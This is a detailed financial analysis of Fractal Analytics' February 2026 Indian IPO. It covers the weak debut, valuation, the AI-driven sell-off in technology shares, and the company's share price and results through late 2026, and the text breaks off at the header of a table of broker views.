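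The 2026 average is also a misleading comparison for a February listing, because the market for new shares improved later in the year. *India IPOs See Losses* (Nair, 2026) put the average for the year's first 18 IPOs, up to early April, at −1.9%. Trendlyne puts the April average at about zero. Aye Finance, a lender that listed in the same week as Fractal, fell 3%, according to Bochanis and Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm. Fractal's open was only slightly worse than the average at the time, though it looks like an outlier next to the full-year figure.

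Fractal's debut looks weaker when compared with similar IPOs. Business Standard's *Small IPOs deliver 17% gains in 2026, beat larger issues* (2026) reports an average listing gain of 13% for offers between ₹1,000 crore and ₹5,000 crore, the range that includes Fractal's. Fractal's issue price was 47 times its yearly profit per share, and IPOs priced at 30 to 50 times earnings between January and August opened at a median gain of 23.2%, according to Business Standard's *Cheaper, fresh-issue IPOs deliver stronger gains for investors who hold on* (2026). Both comparisons include the stronger months after February, so they overstate how far Fractal lagged, but the second still suggests that a high price alone doesn't explain its weak start.

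Fractal's first-day return looks a little worse after adjusting for the rest of the market. At 11:14 am, Fractal was down 4.31%, while the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies, was up about 0.3%. The index finished up 0.83%. Subtracting that gain from Fractal's return at the official close gives a market-adjusted return of −6.7%.

This adjustment covers only Monday, but investors had committed their money by the previous Wednesday, in a week when Indian technology shares sold off. A fuller comparison would start when bidding closed and use an index of technology companies.

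### Why did the price fall when bids exceeded the shares?

The shares opened below the issue price even though investors had bid for 2.66 times the number on offer. Nearly five days passed between the end of bidding and the start of trading, and sentiment changed in that time. Business Today reported that the grey market went from a mild premium during the bidding to a discount of ₹28 to ₹30 just before the listing. The grey market is an imperfect guide, but that discount implied an opening price of ₹870 to ₹872, within 1% of the actual one.

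The bids also overstated how many shares institutions wanted. Institutions outside the anchor group had bid for 31 million more shares than they were allotted. On Monday they could buy shares on the National Stock Exchange for less than ₹900 all day, yet only 7.24 million shares changed hands on the two exchanges, and the price kept falling. Little of the excess was therefore still firm demand at ₹900. Some institutions may have changed their minds since Wednesday, and others had probably bid for more shares than they wanted.

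Trading also brings in a different set of buyers. An investor who is content to keep the Fractal shares they have doesn't support the price, even if they think the shares are worth ₹1,000. The price depends on the people selling that day and on what the last buyer they need, whom economists call the marginal buyer, will pay. Suppose holders want to sell 100 shares at the open, but buyers want only 60 at ₹900. If the price has to fall to ₹876 to attract buyers for the other 40, all 100 sell at ₹876. Indian exchanges set a new share's opening price in roughly this kind of auction.

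Small investors who had missed out in the offer also could do little to hold the price up, because their unfilled bids totalled only ₹26 crore, while trading on the National Stock Exchange reached ₹445 crore by noon.

Ashrafi argues from the 2025 listings that subscription is a poor guide to the opening price. VMS TMT drew bids for 102 times its shares and opened 4.4% below its issue price, while PhysicsWallah drew bids for 1.81 times its shares and opened 33% above. These look like exceptions to a fairly strong link between subscription and opening price. The next table groups 50 listings in Trendlyne's data by subscription multiple. Half are from October to December 2025, and half are the September and October 2026 listings described above.

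| Subscription multiple | Listings | Median gain at the open | Lowest | Highest | Opened below issue price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 15 | 0.0% | −3.6% | 33.0% | 4 |
| 3 to 50 | 21 | 5.3% | −11.5% | 21.4% | 3 |
| Over 50 | 14 | 25.4% | −3.4% | 75.4% | 2 |

Fractal's subscription multiple puts it in the first group, where the median listing opened at its issue price and the four that fell lost between 1.9% and 3.6%. Its 2.67% discount was ordinary for an offer with so few bids, so the opening price added little to what the bidding had already shown.

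### How much money did the sellers leave behind?

Ritter calls the cost of a low issue price "money left on the table", the first-day rise in the share price multiplied by the number of shares sold. For Fractal it was negative, because buyers had paid about ₹163 crore more than their shares were worth at the official close, or nearly 6% of the money raised. Roughly ₹106 crore of that went to Apax, TPG and the other selling shareholders, and the rest to Fractal.

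If the shares had instead closed 14.0% up, the average for 2026, headlines would have described a strong debut, but the company and the selling shareholders would have missed out on almost ₹400 crore. In that sense, a small discount to an issue price at the top of the band is a good result for sellers. It suggests that Fractal and its shareholders got about as much as the market would pay, and perhaps a little more.

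Nearly two-thirds of the money raised in Fractal's IPO went to existing shareholders, but that can't fully explain why the shares opened below the issue price. Abhay Agarwal of the fund manager Piper Serica told Business Standard that private investors who are selling out "go for the highest valuation and don't leave much on the table". He was talking about offers in which all the money goes to existing shareholders. Yet existing shareholders also received 82% of the money raised in the group of expensive IPOs that opened at a median gain of 23.2%.

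Timing probably helped Fractal's sellers too. They fixed the top of the band before bidding began, and sentiment fell further after investors had committed to pay ₹900. A high issue price can also hurt shareholders who plan to sell again. If the weak debut made later buyers more wary, Apax, TPG and the GLM Family Trust, which still held most of their shares, could lose more on those shares than they gained in the IPO.

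## Why were buyers cautious: the price, fear of AI, or a weak market?

A committee of Fractal's independent directors endorsed the price band of ₹857 to ₹900 on 3 February 2026. The band became public on 4 February, the same day an index of Indian technology shares fell 5.9% as investors worried that new AI tools would take work from services firms. Other IPOs were struggling too, and a lender that sold shares on the same three days as Fractal did even worse, so the slow bidding fits a high price and a weak market for new shares. The slide below ₹900 after bidding closed fits fear of AI better, because technology shares dropped sharply in those days while Fractal's issue price stayed the same.

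### How expensive was ₹900?

A price-to-earnings ratio (P/E) is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. Published ratios for Fractal at ₹900 ranged from 62 to 109 because commentators used different profit figures and share counts. The table shows the ratios calculated from the company's figures.

| Profit | Share count | Profit per share | P/E at ₹900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY25 | Average for the year (basic) | ₹14.49 | 62.1 |
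| FY25 | Average, plus shares owed under options (diluted) | ₹13.36 | 67.4 |
| FY25 (₹220.6 crore) | Outstanding after the IPO | ₹12.83 | 70.2 |
| First half of FY26, doubled | Average, diluted | ₹8.18 | 110.0 |
| First half of FY26, doubled (₹141.8 crore) | Outstanding after the IPO | ₹8.25 | 109.1 |
| FY26, as later reported (₹292 crore) | Outstanding after the IPO | ₹16.98 | 53.0 |

The figures of 62 and 67 come from Fractal Analytics' *Basis for Offer Price* (2026), the pricing section of its offer document. India Infoline, a broker, gave about 70. The highest figures were 109.1, in NiftyTrader's *Fractal Analytics Tops ₹900 IPO Price First Time Since Listing* (2026), and "north of 100x", in Entrepreneur India's *Fractal IPO* (2026).

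Estimating Fractal's FY26 profit by doubling the first half made the shares look more expensive than they were. In FY25 the company earned only a third of its yearly profit in the first half (₹72.9 crore of ₹220.6 crore). If FY26 had followed the same pattern, profit would have been about ₹215 crore and the P/E 72, so a careful buyer would probably have assumed a P/E of about 70. The actual profit was higher, at ₹292 crore according to Zerodha, but bidders in February did not know that.

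On any of these bases, the P/E of 47 used in the earlier comparison with other 2026 IPOs is too low. That ratio implies a yearly profit of about ₹329 crore, more than Fractal earned even in FY26. Fractal was more expensive than the IPOs priced at 30 to 50 times earnings, so their median opening gain of 23.2% isn't a fair comparison for its debut.

Fractal's offer document did not compare it with any other company, but investors could still compare its price with those of other technology shares. NiftyTrader's April 2026 comparison put Fractal at 60 to 78 times earnings. Latent View Analytics, a smaller data-analytics company and probably the closest match, was at 31 to 52 times. Two of India's largest technology services firms, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, were at 17.8 and 18.3 times.

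Those figures come from two months after the IPO, but the delay hardly matters for TCS and Infosys, whose share prices would have had to be nearly four times as high to match Fractal's P/E of 67. It matters more for Latent View, whose range is wide. Whalesbook's *Fractal AI Slashes IPO, Valuation in Question*, a less reliable source than the filings, put Latent View's P/E at about 48 in late January. By that figure, Fractal was about 40% more expensive relative to earnings. The Nifty 50 traded at 22.35 times earnings on 3 February, according to Fractal Analytics' *Price Band Advertisement* (2026).

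### Did growth justify the premium?

A high P/E can be reasonable if profit is about to grow quickly. Fractal pointed out that its revenue had grown by 18% a year between FY23 and FY25, while its market grew by 11%. But the broker SBICAPS Securities thought 18% was modest for a company this expensive, according to DealStreetAsia. Growth had also been uneven, at 10.6% in FY24 and 25.9% in FY25.

Existing clients were spending more with Fractal, but that growth was slowing. Fractal reported net revenue retention of 114% for the first half of FY26, down from 119% a year earlier. The 114% means that existing clients as a group, including those that cut back, spent 14% more than they had a year earlier.

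On 17 February, the day after the debut, the broker PL Capital argued that the shares deserved a premium. It cited steady revenue and strong client retention, called the shares inexpensive, and forecast that profit would grow by 44.5% a year from FY26 to FY28. That would raise profit from ₹292 crore in FY26 to about ₹610 crore in FY28, and ₹900 a share would be 25 times FY28 profit. Buyers who paid ₹900 therefore needed profit to more than double in two years to bring the P/E near the Nifty 50's.

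Most brokers thought that bet was worth making, though only for long-term investors, according to Business Today. GEPL Capital's *Fractal Analytics Ltd IPO Note* recommended subscribing even though it put the P/E at 79, which matches none of the calculations above. Sushil Finance was more wary, citing "elevated valuation risks" in the title of its *Fractal Analytics Limited IPO Review* (2026). This mix of views is consistent with the price making investors hesitate without putting them off altogether.

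### How far had Fractal already cut?

Fractal planned to sell ₹4,900 crore of shares when it filed its draft prospectus in August 2025. A Zerodha article of 28 January put the target at ₹2,800 crore to ₹3,000 crore, and the final figure in the 2 February prospectus was ₹2,834 crore. Velamakanni told Reuters that Fractal had been advised to "leave money on the table" because AI was a new category for investors. Whalesbook's *Fractal Analytics IPO Priced Lower Amid GPU Woes* quotes him attributing the advice to bankers and leading fund managers.

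The sell-off in Indian technology shares didn't cause the cut in the size of Fractal's IPO. It began on 4 February, a week after the press had reported the smaller target. Fractal's advisers must have already doubted that investors would buy ₹4,900 crore of its shares.

The best benchmark for the IPO price is a private sale in July 2025, when a group of funds bought about 6% of Fractal from Apax for $150 million. The sale valued the company at about $2.44 billion, according to a notice from the buyers' lawyers on Legal 500. Venture Intelligence's *IPO-bound Fractal Analytics raises $170-M; Apax makes secondary sale* gives the valuation as ₹20,978 crore.

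At ₹900 a share, Fractal was worth ₹15,477 crore, 26% less than its July valuation. That overstates the price cut, because the July valuation also counted shares that Fractal might issue later, for example to employees with options. The price per share is a better guide, and it fell 19%, from ₹1,110 to ₹900. Investors in July actually paid ₹5,550 a share, but Fractal then gave every shareholder four free shares for each one held, which made that equivalent to ₹1,110.

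The cut was about 23% in dollars, larger than in rupees because the rupee had weakened. DealStreetAsia gives a lower IPO valuation of ₹14,450 crore, which excludes the new shares and would make the cut look even larger. The IPO still valued Fractal at about $1.7 billion, more than the $1.55 billion Venture Intelligence gives for the previous funding round, led by TPG.

The sellers had therefore come down in price, but 67 times earnings was still a lot for a new investor to pay. The July buyers had negotiated privately, weeks before Fractal filed for its IPO, and may have paid too much.

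Fractal could also have lowered the price band once technology shares began to fall. The rules allow a revision if the company keeps bidding open for at least three more working days. Fractal kept the band, so investors were offered shares at a price set before the sell-off.

### What set off the February sell-off?

In January, the American AI developer Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. The plug-ins can carry out tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis on their own, according to Outlook Money's *Infosys, TCS, HCL Tech Shares Fall Up To 9%*. Technology shares fell in the United States on 3 February, with the research firm Gartner losing 21%, and in India the next morning. Infosys fell by as much as 8.9% during the day.

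Indian technology shares fell sharply for a second time on 12 February, the day after Fractal's bidding closed. The Nifty IT index, which tracks them, lost 5.5%, while the Nifty 50 lost only 0.6%, according to Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026). TCS fell to its lowest price in a year. By Friday 13 February the Nifty IT had lost 8.2% in its worst week since April 2025, and the month's losses had reached about $50 billion, Kumar M and Mandayam of Reuters reported.

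The table sets these falls beside Fractal's timetable and the grey market premium.

| Date | Fractal | Technology shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Directors endorse the band; grey market premium of ₹180 | US technology shares fall |
| 4 February | Price band becomes public | Nifty IT down 5.9% |
| 9 to 11 February | Public bidding; premium of ₹7 on the last morning | Nifty IT down about 1.4% over the three days |
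| 12 February | Allotment | Nifty IT down 5.5% |
| 13 February | Shares reach buyers' accounts | Nifty IT down 1.4% |
| 16 February, before trading | Grey market discount of ₹28 to ₹30 | Not applicable |

AI was only one reason for the falls. Vinod Nair of the broker Geojit Investments told Rediff that strong American employment figures had driven the drop on 12 February by making an early cut in US interest rates less likely. He said worries about AI had added to the drop. Others thought technology shares had become too expensive.

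Later events support the AI explanation, though. After Fractal's debut, IBM shares fell 13.2% in their worst day in more than 25 years when Anthropic said its Claude Code tool could modernise the old programming languages that run on IBM systems, according to Zerodha's *Tech meltdown pushes Nifty below 25,450*. On 15 September, Indian technology shares rose when AI executives called for slower development, according to a Reuters report carried by Zerodha's *HCL Technologies*. That rise strongly suggests that investors saw faster AI progress as a threat to these companies.

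### What does the grey market premium add?

The premium fell from ₹180 on 3 February to ₹7 on the morning of 11 February, according to Outlook Money. Vipul Bhowar of Waterfield Advisors, a wealth management firm, blamed the fall on fear of AI. The timing is consistent with his explanation and with two others.

Traders who quoted ₹180 on 3 February hadn't yet seen the price band. If they expected a lower issue price, the premium would have shrunk on 4 February even without a sell-off. Outlook Money also linked the slide to the weak bidding, which began on 9 February. With quotes for only two dates, nobody can divide the ₹173 fall among the price, the sell-off and the bidding.

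Between the morning of 11 February and the listing, the grey market price went from a ₹7 premium to a discount of ₹28 to ₹30. Neither the issue price, which was already public, nor the bidding, which improved when institutions rushed in that afternoon, should have lowered the premium. Technology shares had meanwhile fallen by nearly 7% in two days, so the sell-off is the most likely cause, as far as grey market quotes can be trusted.

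### Why would AI hurt an AI company?

Better AI tools could hurt Fractal even though it sells AI, because most of its revenue comes from services, which rely heavily on employees' time. Suppose a client pays for 100 hours of an analyst's time and a new tool cuts the job to 70 hours. A supplier that charges by the hour loses 30% of the revenue unless it raises its rates or the client orders more work. The client might also buy the tool and do the job itself.

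Fractal still seemed to depend on adding people to grow. In the first half of FY26, its revenue was 19.9% higher than a year earlier and its headcount was 20.3% higher. PL Capital's case for the shares included a "decoupling" of revenue from headcount. Revenue did grow faster than headcount between FY23 and FY25, by 39% compared with 24%, but not in the first half of FY26.

The Claude Cowork plug-ins could also do data analysis. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsights told Rediff that generic technology services could lose 5% to 10% of their core coding work to the new tools, and operations such as finance and procurement could lose 10% to 15%. Neither category describes Fractal very well, and Vasu didn't estimate the effect on analytics. Fractal warned investors that competitors might replicate its AI systems.

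The opposing argument is that companies need help to use these tools. JP Morgan called technology services firms "the plumbers in the tech world", according to Kumar M and Mandayam. Even if AI agents rewrite a company's software on request, somebody still has to connect it to the company's data and other systems and check that it works. Ravi Kumar, the chief executive of Cognizant, another large services firm, argued that if clients could get results just by plugging in a tool, services firms would already have lost the business over the past three years.

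This argument is stronger for Fractal than for a general outsourcing company, because connecting AI to clients' data is most of what Fractal does. Nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, its existing clients were also still spending 14% more than a year before. But those figures end in September 2025, months before the plug-ins came out, so bidders couldn't use them to judge whether the newest tools would change clients' behaviour.

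Investors who wanted to bet on AI had few ways to do it in India. AI-led work brought in $10 billion to $12 billion of the technology industry's projected $315 billion revenue in FY26, according to Nasscom, the industry association, in figures reported by Zerodha. Outlook Money described India as an "anti-AI trade" for global investors, because its technology firms employ so many people to do work that AI might take over. As a rare AI listing, Fractal could have attracted those investors, but they could also have treated it as another Indian technology services firm. The second view had obvious appeal during the sell-off, since a fund manager cutting exposure to the sector had little reason to make an exception for a company that hadn't yet traded.

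### How did other IPOs do in the same weeks?

If the whole market for new shares was weak, companies unrelated to AI should have struggled too. The best comparison is Aye Finance, a lender that took bids on the same three days as Fractal and listed on the same morning. In both offers, institutions had a little over half of the shares in the public round, so the subscription multiples are reasonably comparable.

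| | Fractal | Aye Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Offer size | ₹2,834 crore | ₹1,010 crore |
| Overall subscription | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Institutions | 4.18 | 1.5 |
| Non-institutional investors | 1.06 | 0.05 |
| Retail investors | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Grey market discount just before listing | 3.1% to 3.3% | 2.3% to 3.1% |
| Opening price against issue price | −2.67% | 0% |
| First-day close against issue price | −5.87% | −0.16% |

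Aye Finance's bidding figures come from PTI's *Aye Finance IPO Subscribed 97% on Final Day*. According to Entrepreneur India's *Aye Finance IPO Subscribed 97% on Share Basis; QIBs Drive Demand* (2026), the exchange counted the shares on offer at the bottom of the price band, as it did for Fractal, and bids covered the offer at the top price. The figures therefore don't mean that the offer failed. The grey market quotes come from Nahar's *Aye Finance shares make a flat market debut* (2026), and the closing price from Free Press Journal's *Aye Finance makes muted debut*. The 3% fall mentioned earlier for Aye Finance probably covers the rest of its first week.

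Fractal drew stronger bidding than Aye Finance, a lender, in all three investor classes. Wealthy individuals barely bid for Aye's shares, and its retail quota went unfilled. If fear of AI had been the main reason for caution, Aye would probably have done better than Fractal. This suggests that much of the caution during Fractal's bidding was about IPOs in general.

On the first day of trading, shares in the lender Aye Finance closed almost exactly at their issue price, while Fractal's fell by nearly 6%. Aye Finance is only one company, and it may have set a more modest price, but a general dislike of new shares can't easily explain the difference.

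Shadowfax Technologies, a logistics company, is weaker evidence. A March Reuters report, carried by Zerodha, grouped it with Fractal among recent listings that had struggled on their debuts, and attributed the poor mood to a sell-off in technology services shares. But Shadowfax listed in January, before the February sell-off, so its poor debut must have had another cause. The year's first 18 IPOs lost an average of 1.9%, which also points to a weak market.

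Indian IPOs raised a record ₹1.9 trillion in FY26, so a shortage of money wasn't the problem. The figure comes from Business Today's *India IPO market maturing; investors seek profits & fair valuations* (2026), which reports findings by the accounting firm Grant Thornton Bharat. The firm thought investors had become choosier about valuation, earnings and governance. Such investors would be especially wary of Fractal, with its high P/E and short record of profit, so the weak market and the high price aren't fully separate explanations.

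### Did Gulf investors stay away?

EnterpriseAM's *Fractal Analytics drops 5% on debut, valued at INR 148.1 bn* reported that Gulf sovereign and institutional investors stayed out of the anchor round, and took this as a sign of lukewarm interest in Indian AI firms. The claim that they stayed out appears to be wrong, since Manchanada's account of the round lists the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, among the buyers.

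The error may have come from Outlook Business's partial list of foreign anchors, which included Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Societe Generale but no Gulf fund. Foreign portfolio investors took 34% of the anchor shares, so there is little sign of a foreign boycott. They committed their money on 6 February, two days after the first big fall in technology shares.

### Which explanation fits the timing?

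The best test is the period after bidding closed, when the issue price could no longer change. From the close on 11 February to the close on 13 February, the Nifty IT fell 6.9% and the Nifty 50 fell 1.9%. On the next trading day, Fractal closed 5.87% below its issue price, while Aye Finance hardly moved. Fractal's first-day loss was much closer to the technology sector's fall than to the wider market's. Fear of AI therefore best explains this part of the decline, though US interest rates may have contributed.

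The sell-off in technology shares can't explain all of the earlier caution. The smaller offer predated it, and the slow first two days of bidding were partly normal, since institutions now bid late in most Indian IPOs. Technology shares were also fairly calm during the bidding. Some retail investors and wealthy individuals may have stayed away because of the fall on 4 February, but both groups also stayed away from a lender's IPO.

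The sell-off may also explain why Velamakanni spoke of leaving money on the table even though the shares then opened below the issue price. The Nifty IT lost about 15% between 3 February, when the directors endorsed the band, and 13 February. If Fractal's value fell in line with the index, the opening price of ₹876 corresponds to about ₹1,033 before the sell-off. At that price, buyers at ₹900 would have had an opening gain of about 15%, close to the 2026 average. This estimate is rough because Fractal had no market price on 3 February and might have fallen by more or less than the index. It suggests that ₹900 could have been a fairly ordinary IPO price when Fractal chose it but was high by the time the shares traded.

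The price and the fear of AI are hard to separate even in principle, because a high P/E depends on expected growth. Suppose an investor expects a company's profit to grow by 30% a year for five years, then reads about Claude Cowork and lowers the forecast to 20%. Expected profit in the fifth year falls by a third, and so does the price the investor should pay, assuming the same P/E at the end of the five years. That investor might tell a reporter either that Fractal was too expensive or that AI threatened its business, and mean much the same thing.

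## How have the shares and the business done since?

Since the debut, Fractal's shares have traded as much as 24% above the ₹900 issue price and as much as 19% below it. People who bought in the IPO could have sold at a profit for about two months, from late April until some time after mid-June. The price had fallen to ₹728.15 by 23 October, and a rise of about 13% on 4 November probably still left it below ₹900. The business has done better than the shares. Profit in the six months to September 2026 was more than double that of the same months of 2025, though a weaker rupee helped a good deal.

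### The price since February

Most of the prices below come from Reuters reports carried by Zerodha. The others are mainly from Trendlyne, Stock Analysis' *Fractal Analytics Limited (NSE:FRACTAL)*, Share.Market and sharpely's *Annual Reports and Financial Documents*. Some are closing prices and others are intraday prices.

| Date | Price (₹) | Against ₹900 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 888.25 | −1% | PL Capital starts coverage with a "buy" |
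| 25 February | 808.65 | −10% | AI fears hit technology shares again |
| 6 March | 793 | −12% | First results as a listed company |
| 16 March | About 764 | −15% | First trading day after half the anchor shares come free |
| March low | 733.70 | −18% | Lowest price of the spring |
| 22 April | Above 900 | Above | NiftyTrader reports the first move past ₹900 |
| 12 May | 1,097.55 | +22% | January to March results |
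| May high | About 1,120 | +24% | Remaining anchor shares come free on 13 May |
| 7 July | 850 | −6% | Finance chief's resignation |
| 24 July | 795 | −12% | April to June results |
| 11 August | 824.05 | −8% | Kotak sets a ₹1,000 target |
| 23 October | 728.15 | −19% | Price falls below the March low |
| 4 November | Up about 13% on the day | Probably below | July to September results |

NiftyTrader's claim about 22 April can be true only of closing prices. Stock Analysis reported a high of ₹921.00 between the listing and 2 April, so the shares had already traded above ₹900, most likely in the week of the debut.

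News reports also measure Fractal's return from different starting points. In July, Reuters reported that the shares, at ₹850, were up 0.3% since the IPO. That is correct measured from the first day's official close of ₹847.15, but an investor who had paid the issue price of ₹900 was down 5.6%.

Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) reported the 13% jump during trading on 4 November. If the shares had not moved since 23 October, that jump would have taken them to about ₹823. For the jump to bring them back to ₹900, they would have had to rise more than 9% in the seven weekdays before the results. Zerodha's undated page gives a market value of ₹13,048 crore, or about ₹750 a share, which also suggests a price well under ₹900.

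The wider market fell too. The Nifty 50 was just above 23,900 on the morning of 4 November, according to Business Standard, about 6% below the 25,450 level it had fallen through in late February. With the shares at ₹823, a buyer in the IPO would have been down about 9%, only a few points worse than the index. The Nifty IT index would be a fairer comparison, but starting from the listing on 16 February would leave out the sell-off after the price band was set.

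### How did the shares react to results?

Fractal has reported four quarters since it listed.

| Quarter | Reported | Revenue (₹ crore) | Revenue growth on the year | Net profit (₹ crore) | Profit growth on the year | Share price move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 5 March | 854 | 21% | 100 | 11% | +5% |
| January to March 2026 | 12 May | 886 | 17% | 116 | 109% | +3.6% |
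| April to June 2026 | 23 July | 913 | 20% | 72 | 92% | −7.7% |
| July to September 2026 | 3 November | 957 | 20% | 79 | 139% | About +13% |

The profit figures come from Fractal Analytics' own releases, including *Newly Listed Fractal Crosses Rs 100 Cr PAT in Q3* and *Fractal Reports Profit Growth of 109% for Q4* (2026). Fractal reported FY26 profit of ₹286.8 crore, slightly less than the ₹292 crore figure from Zerodha in the earlier table of P/E ratios. The higher figure probably excludes minority shareholders' share of losses at Fractal's subsidiaries.

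The shares fell after the July report and jumped after the November one, although the two reports look similar when compared with a year earlier. Comparing each quarter with the one before explains more. In April to June, profit fell 37% from the previous quarter, and the adjusted EBITDA margin (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, as a percentage of revenue) dropped from 22% to 17%. In July to September, revenue rose 4.8% and profit 9.5% from the previous quarter. The share price was also about ₹861 just before the July report and probably a good deal lower just before the November one.

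Part of the July disappointment was seasonal. Fractal earned only a quarter of its FY26 profit in the first half, so a weak June quarter after a strong March one was not unusual.

The March quarter's results also made the business look slightly stronger than it was. Morgan Stanley said revenue had missed estimates because of weak business in the Asia-Pacific region, while higher non-operating income and smaller losses at associates (companies Fractal partly owns) had supported earnings. One associate, Qure.ai, can noticeably affect group profit. Fractal's share of Qure.ai's losses reduced profit by ₹23 crore in April to June, when the group earned ₹72 crore.

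The shares rose 23% between 2 April and 27 April, when they closed at ₹972.25, according to Stock Analysis. This rally is harder to explain, because Fractal published no results in that period. Investors seem to have changed their minds about the company without new figures.

The departures did less visible damage. Ashwath Bhat, the chief financial officer, resigned on 6 July for what the company said were personal reasons, and the shares fell 2.5% the next day. Shilpa Kedia, from Johnson & Johnson's medical devices business in India, replaced him in October. On 23 September Fractal disclosed that Matthew Gennone, its chief commercial officer and the head of Cogentiq, had also resigned. His departure may matter more in the long run, because the optimistic case for the shares relies on products like Cogentiq.

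### How much of the growth came from the rupee?

Revenue for July to September grew 20% in rupees but only 10% at constant exchange rates. Fractal reports in rupees, while most of its clients pay in dollars and other foreign currencies. If an American client pays $1 million a year and the dollar goes from ₹87 to ₹95, Fractal's revenue from that client rises about 9%, from ₹8.7 crore to ₹9.5 crore, even though the client has bought nothing extra. The 10% figure removes this effect by converting both years' revenue at the same rates.

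So about half of Fractal's recent growth came from currency movements. Growth at constant exchange rates has also slowed, from 14% in October to December 2025, according to Prabhudas Lilladher's *Fractal Analytics (FRACTAL IN)* (2026), to 9% in April to June 2026. Revenue at constant rates fell 0.4% between January to March and April to June, Bhat told analysts in Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Q1 FY2027 Earnings Conference Call* (2026).

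A weak rupee raises profit as well, because Fractal earns dollars and pays many of its employees in rupees. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, rose by 0.29 percentage points in April to June compared with a year earlier. Bhat broke the change down:

| Cause | Effect on gross margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Weaker rupee | +2.73 |
| Annual pay rises | −0.75 |
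| Hiring ahead of growth | −1.69 |
| Total | +0.29 |

Without the currency effect, the margin would have shrunk by more than two points. On that quarter's revenue, the 2.73 points were worth about ₹25 crore before tax, while net profit rose by ₹35 crore. Some of the improvement came from the company itself, since sales and administrative costs fell from 26.2% of revenue to 24.3%, but the 92% profit growth overstates how much the business improved.

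The same caution applies to revenue from existing clients. Net revenue retention was 117% in April to June, up from 108% a year earlier, but Fractal calculates it in rupees, according to a footnote in its *Performance Update* (2026). Currency movements added about 10% to group revenue that quarter, so existing clients were probably spending only about 6% more in their own currencies.

### Is AI taking work away?

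In February, investors feared that better AI tools would let clients do without firms like Fractal. Velamakanni conceded part of this on the July call. He said one-off analysis and dashboard building were going to zero or already there, and that a job that once took a year might now take a month. He argued that new work would more than make up for it, with a thousand such projects where there used to be ten.

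The results so far support him for some types of client. Healthcare revenue grew 79% year on year in July to September, and revenue from banks and insurers grew 30%. Both increases are too large to be due to the exchange rate alone. Revenue from consumer goods and retail, Fractal's largest industry, grew 11%, which is close to zero after adjusting for the rupee's fall.

Revenue from technology, media and telecom clients fell 22% in April to June, pulling the total down. Without them, Fractal.ai, the main segment, would have grown 37% instead of 21%. Fractal blamed problems at particular clients. In a March note, Prabhudas Lilladher agreed that the weakness was client-specific but called it "more structural" than the softness in consumer goods. Technology companies are the clients best able to build their own AI systems, so a permanent loss of work there would fit the February fears. However,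 revenue from this group rose 6% in the latest quarter from the previous one, which is mild evidence against a permanent loss.

Between September 2025 and June 2026, Fractal's quarterly revenue rose 14% in rupees, while its headcount rose about 5%, to 6,029. This looks like the break between revenue and headcount that PL Capital had predicted, though currency movements again account for some of the gap. Revenue per billable employee, averaged over twelve months, rose only 3%.

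The AI developers are also becoming a sales channel for Fractal. Velamakanni said that five of the quarter's largest deals had come through partners, and Fractal lists OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. Anthropic's plug-ins had helped set off the February sell-off. A company like Fractal can evidently lose some work to such tools and win other work installing them, but Fractal's accounts don't separate the two effects.

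Products are growing faster than services, but from a very small base. Their yearly sales rate rose 39% to about ₹150 crore. In June, Cogentiq had more than ten clients and a "qualified pipeline" of possible sales worth $4 million, about 1% of Fractal's annual revenue. Even if all those sales came through, Fractal would still be a services company.

In *Fractal Analytics bets on large AI deals, partnerships to drive growth* (2026), Velamakanni told Business Standard that he is also counting on bigger contracts and acquisitions, and that Fractal had not acquired any companies since the listing. Eight clients each brought in more than $10 million in the twelve months to September, up from seven a year earlier but down from nine in the twelve months to June.

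### Cash

Fractal's operations used ₹103 crore of cash in April to June, although it reported a profit of ₹72 crore. The outflow isn't alarming, because the company pays staff bonuses for the whole previous year in that quarter, and the outflow was larger a year earlier, at ₹129 crore.

Cash flow is more informative over a full year. In the twelve months to June 2026, operating cash flow was 70% of adjusted EBITDA, or roughly ₹430 crore, according to Fractal's July presentation. Net profit was about ₹321 crore, so the reported profits seem to be turning into cash.

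The company had ₹1,638 crore in cash, mutual funds and deposits at the end of June. Of this, ₹689 crore was unspent IPO money, about two-thirds of what the new shares had raised. Fractal had so far used the proceeds mainly to repay ₹289 crore of debt in April. It had therefore not yet done most of the growth spending it described to bidders.

### Lock-ins and shareholders

The first lock-in on anchor investors' shares ended on Saturday 14 March, according to Zerodha, freeing about 6.9 million shares, or about twelve days of average trading. The price was about ₹764 the following Monday, so an anchor who sold then took a 15% loss. There is little sign that anchors rushed to sell, since the price had recovered to ₹792.65 by 2 April.

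The second lock-in ended on 13 May, the day after the March quarter's results came out. This time the anchors had gains of more than 20%, which made selling more tempting. The share price fell to ₹1,004.90 by 5 June, according to Stock Analysis' *Fractal Analytics Earnings Call Transcripts*. Some anchors may have taken profits, but nothing links the fall specifically to them.

A much larger block of shares became free to sell in mid-August. SEBI's rules generally bar pre-IPO shareholders outside the founders' group from selling for six months after allotment. Apax, TPG and the GLM Family Trust had kept about 80 million shares between them, more than twice as many as were sold in the whole IPO. Private equity firms usually sell eventually, so the prospect of those sales could have held the price down between August and October even if none of the three sold any shares.

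Fractal also added to the supply of shares by issuing about 2.1 million, a little over 1% of the company, to staff who exercised options between 31 August and 23 October, according to sharpely's list of company filings.

Retail investors had already cut their holdings from 8.08% of the company to 6.98% by the end of March, before the shares rallied to ₹1,120. The drop of about 1.9 million shares equals some 60% of what retail applicants received in the IPO. But retail investors had held nearly 14 million shares, more than four times what those applicants received, so many of the sellers may have been employees or people who had bought before the IPO, some of them at far lower prices, rather than applicants selling at a loss.

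At the end of March, foreign institutions held 40.48% of Fractal, domestic institutions 13.25% and the founders' group 16.97%, according to MarketsMojo's *Fractal Analyt*. Institutions had supplied most of the demand in the IPO, and six weeks later they still owned more than half the company.

### Why do the analysts disagree?

Analysts' price targets for Fractal run from ₹710 to ₹1,260. Three of the five brokers below belong to groups that managed the IPO, which gives them a business relationship with the company.

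| Broker | Coverage or target reported | View | Target (₹) | Group managed the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
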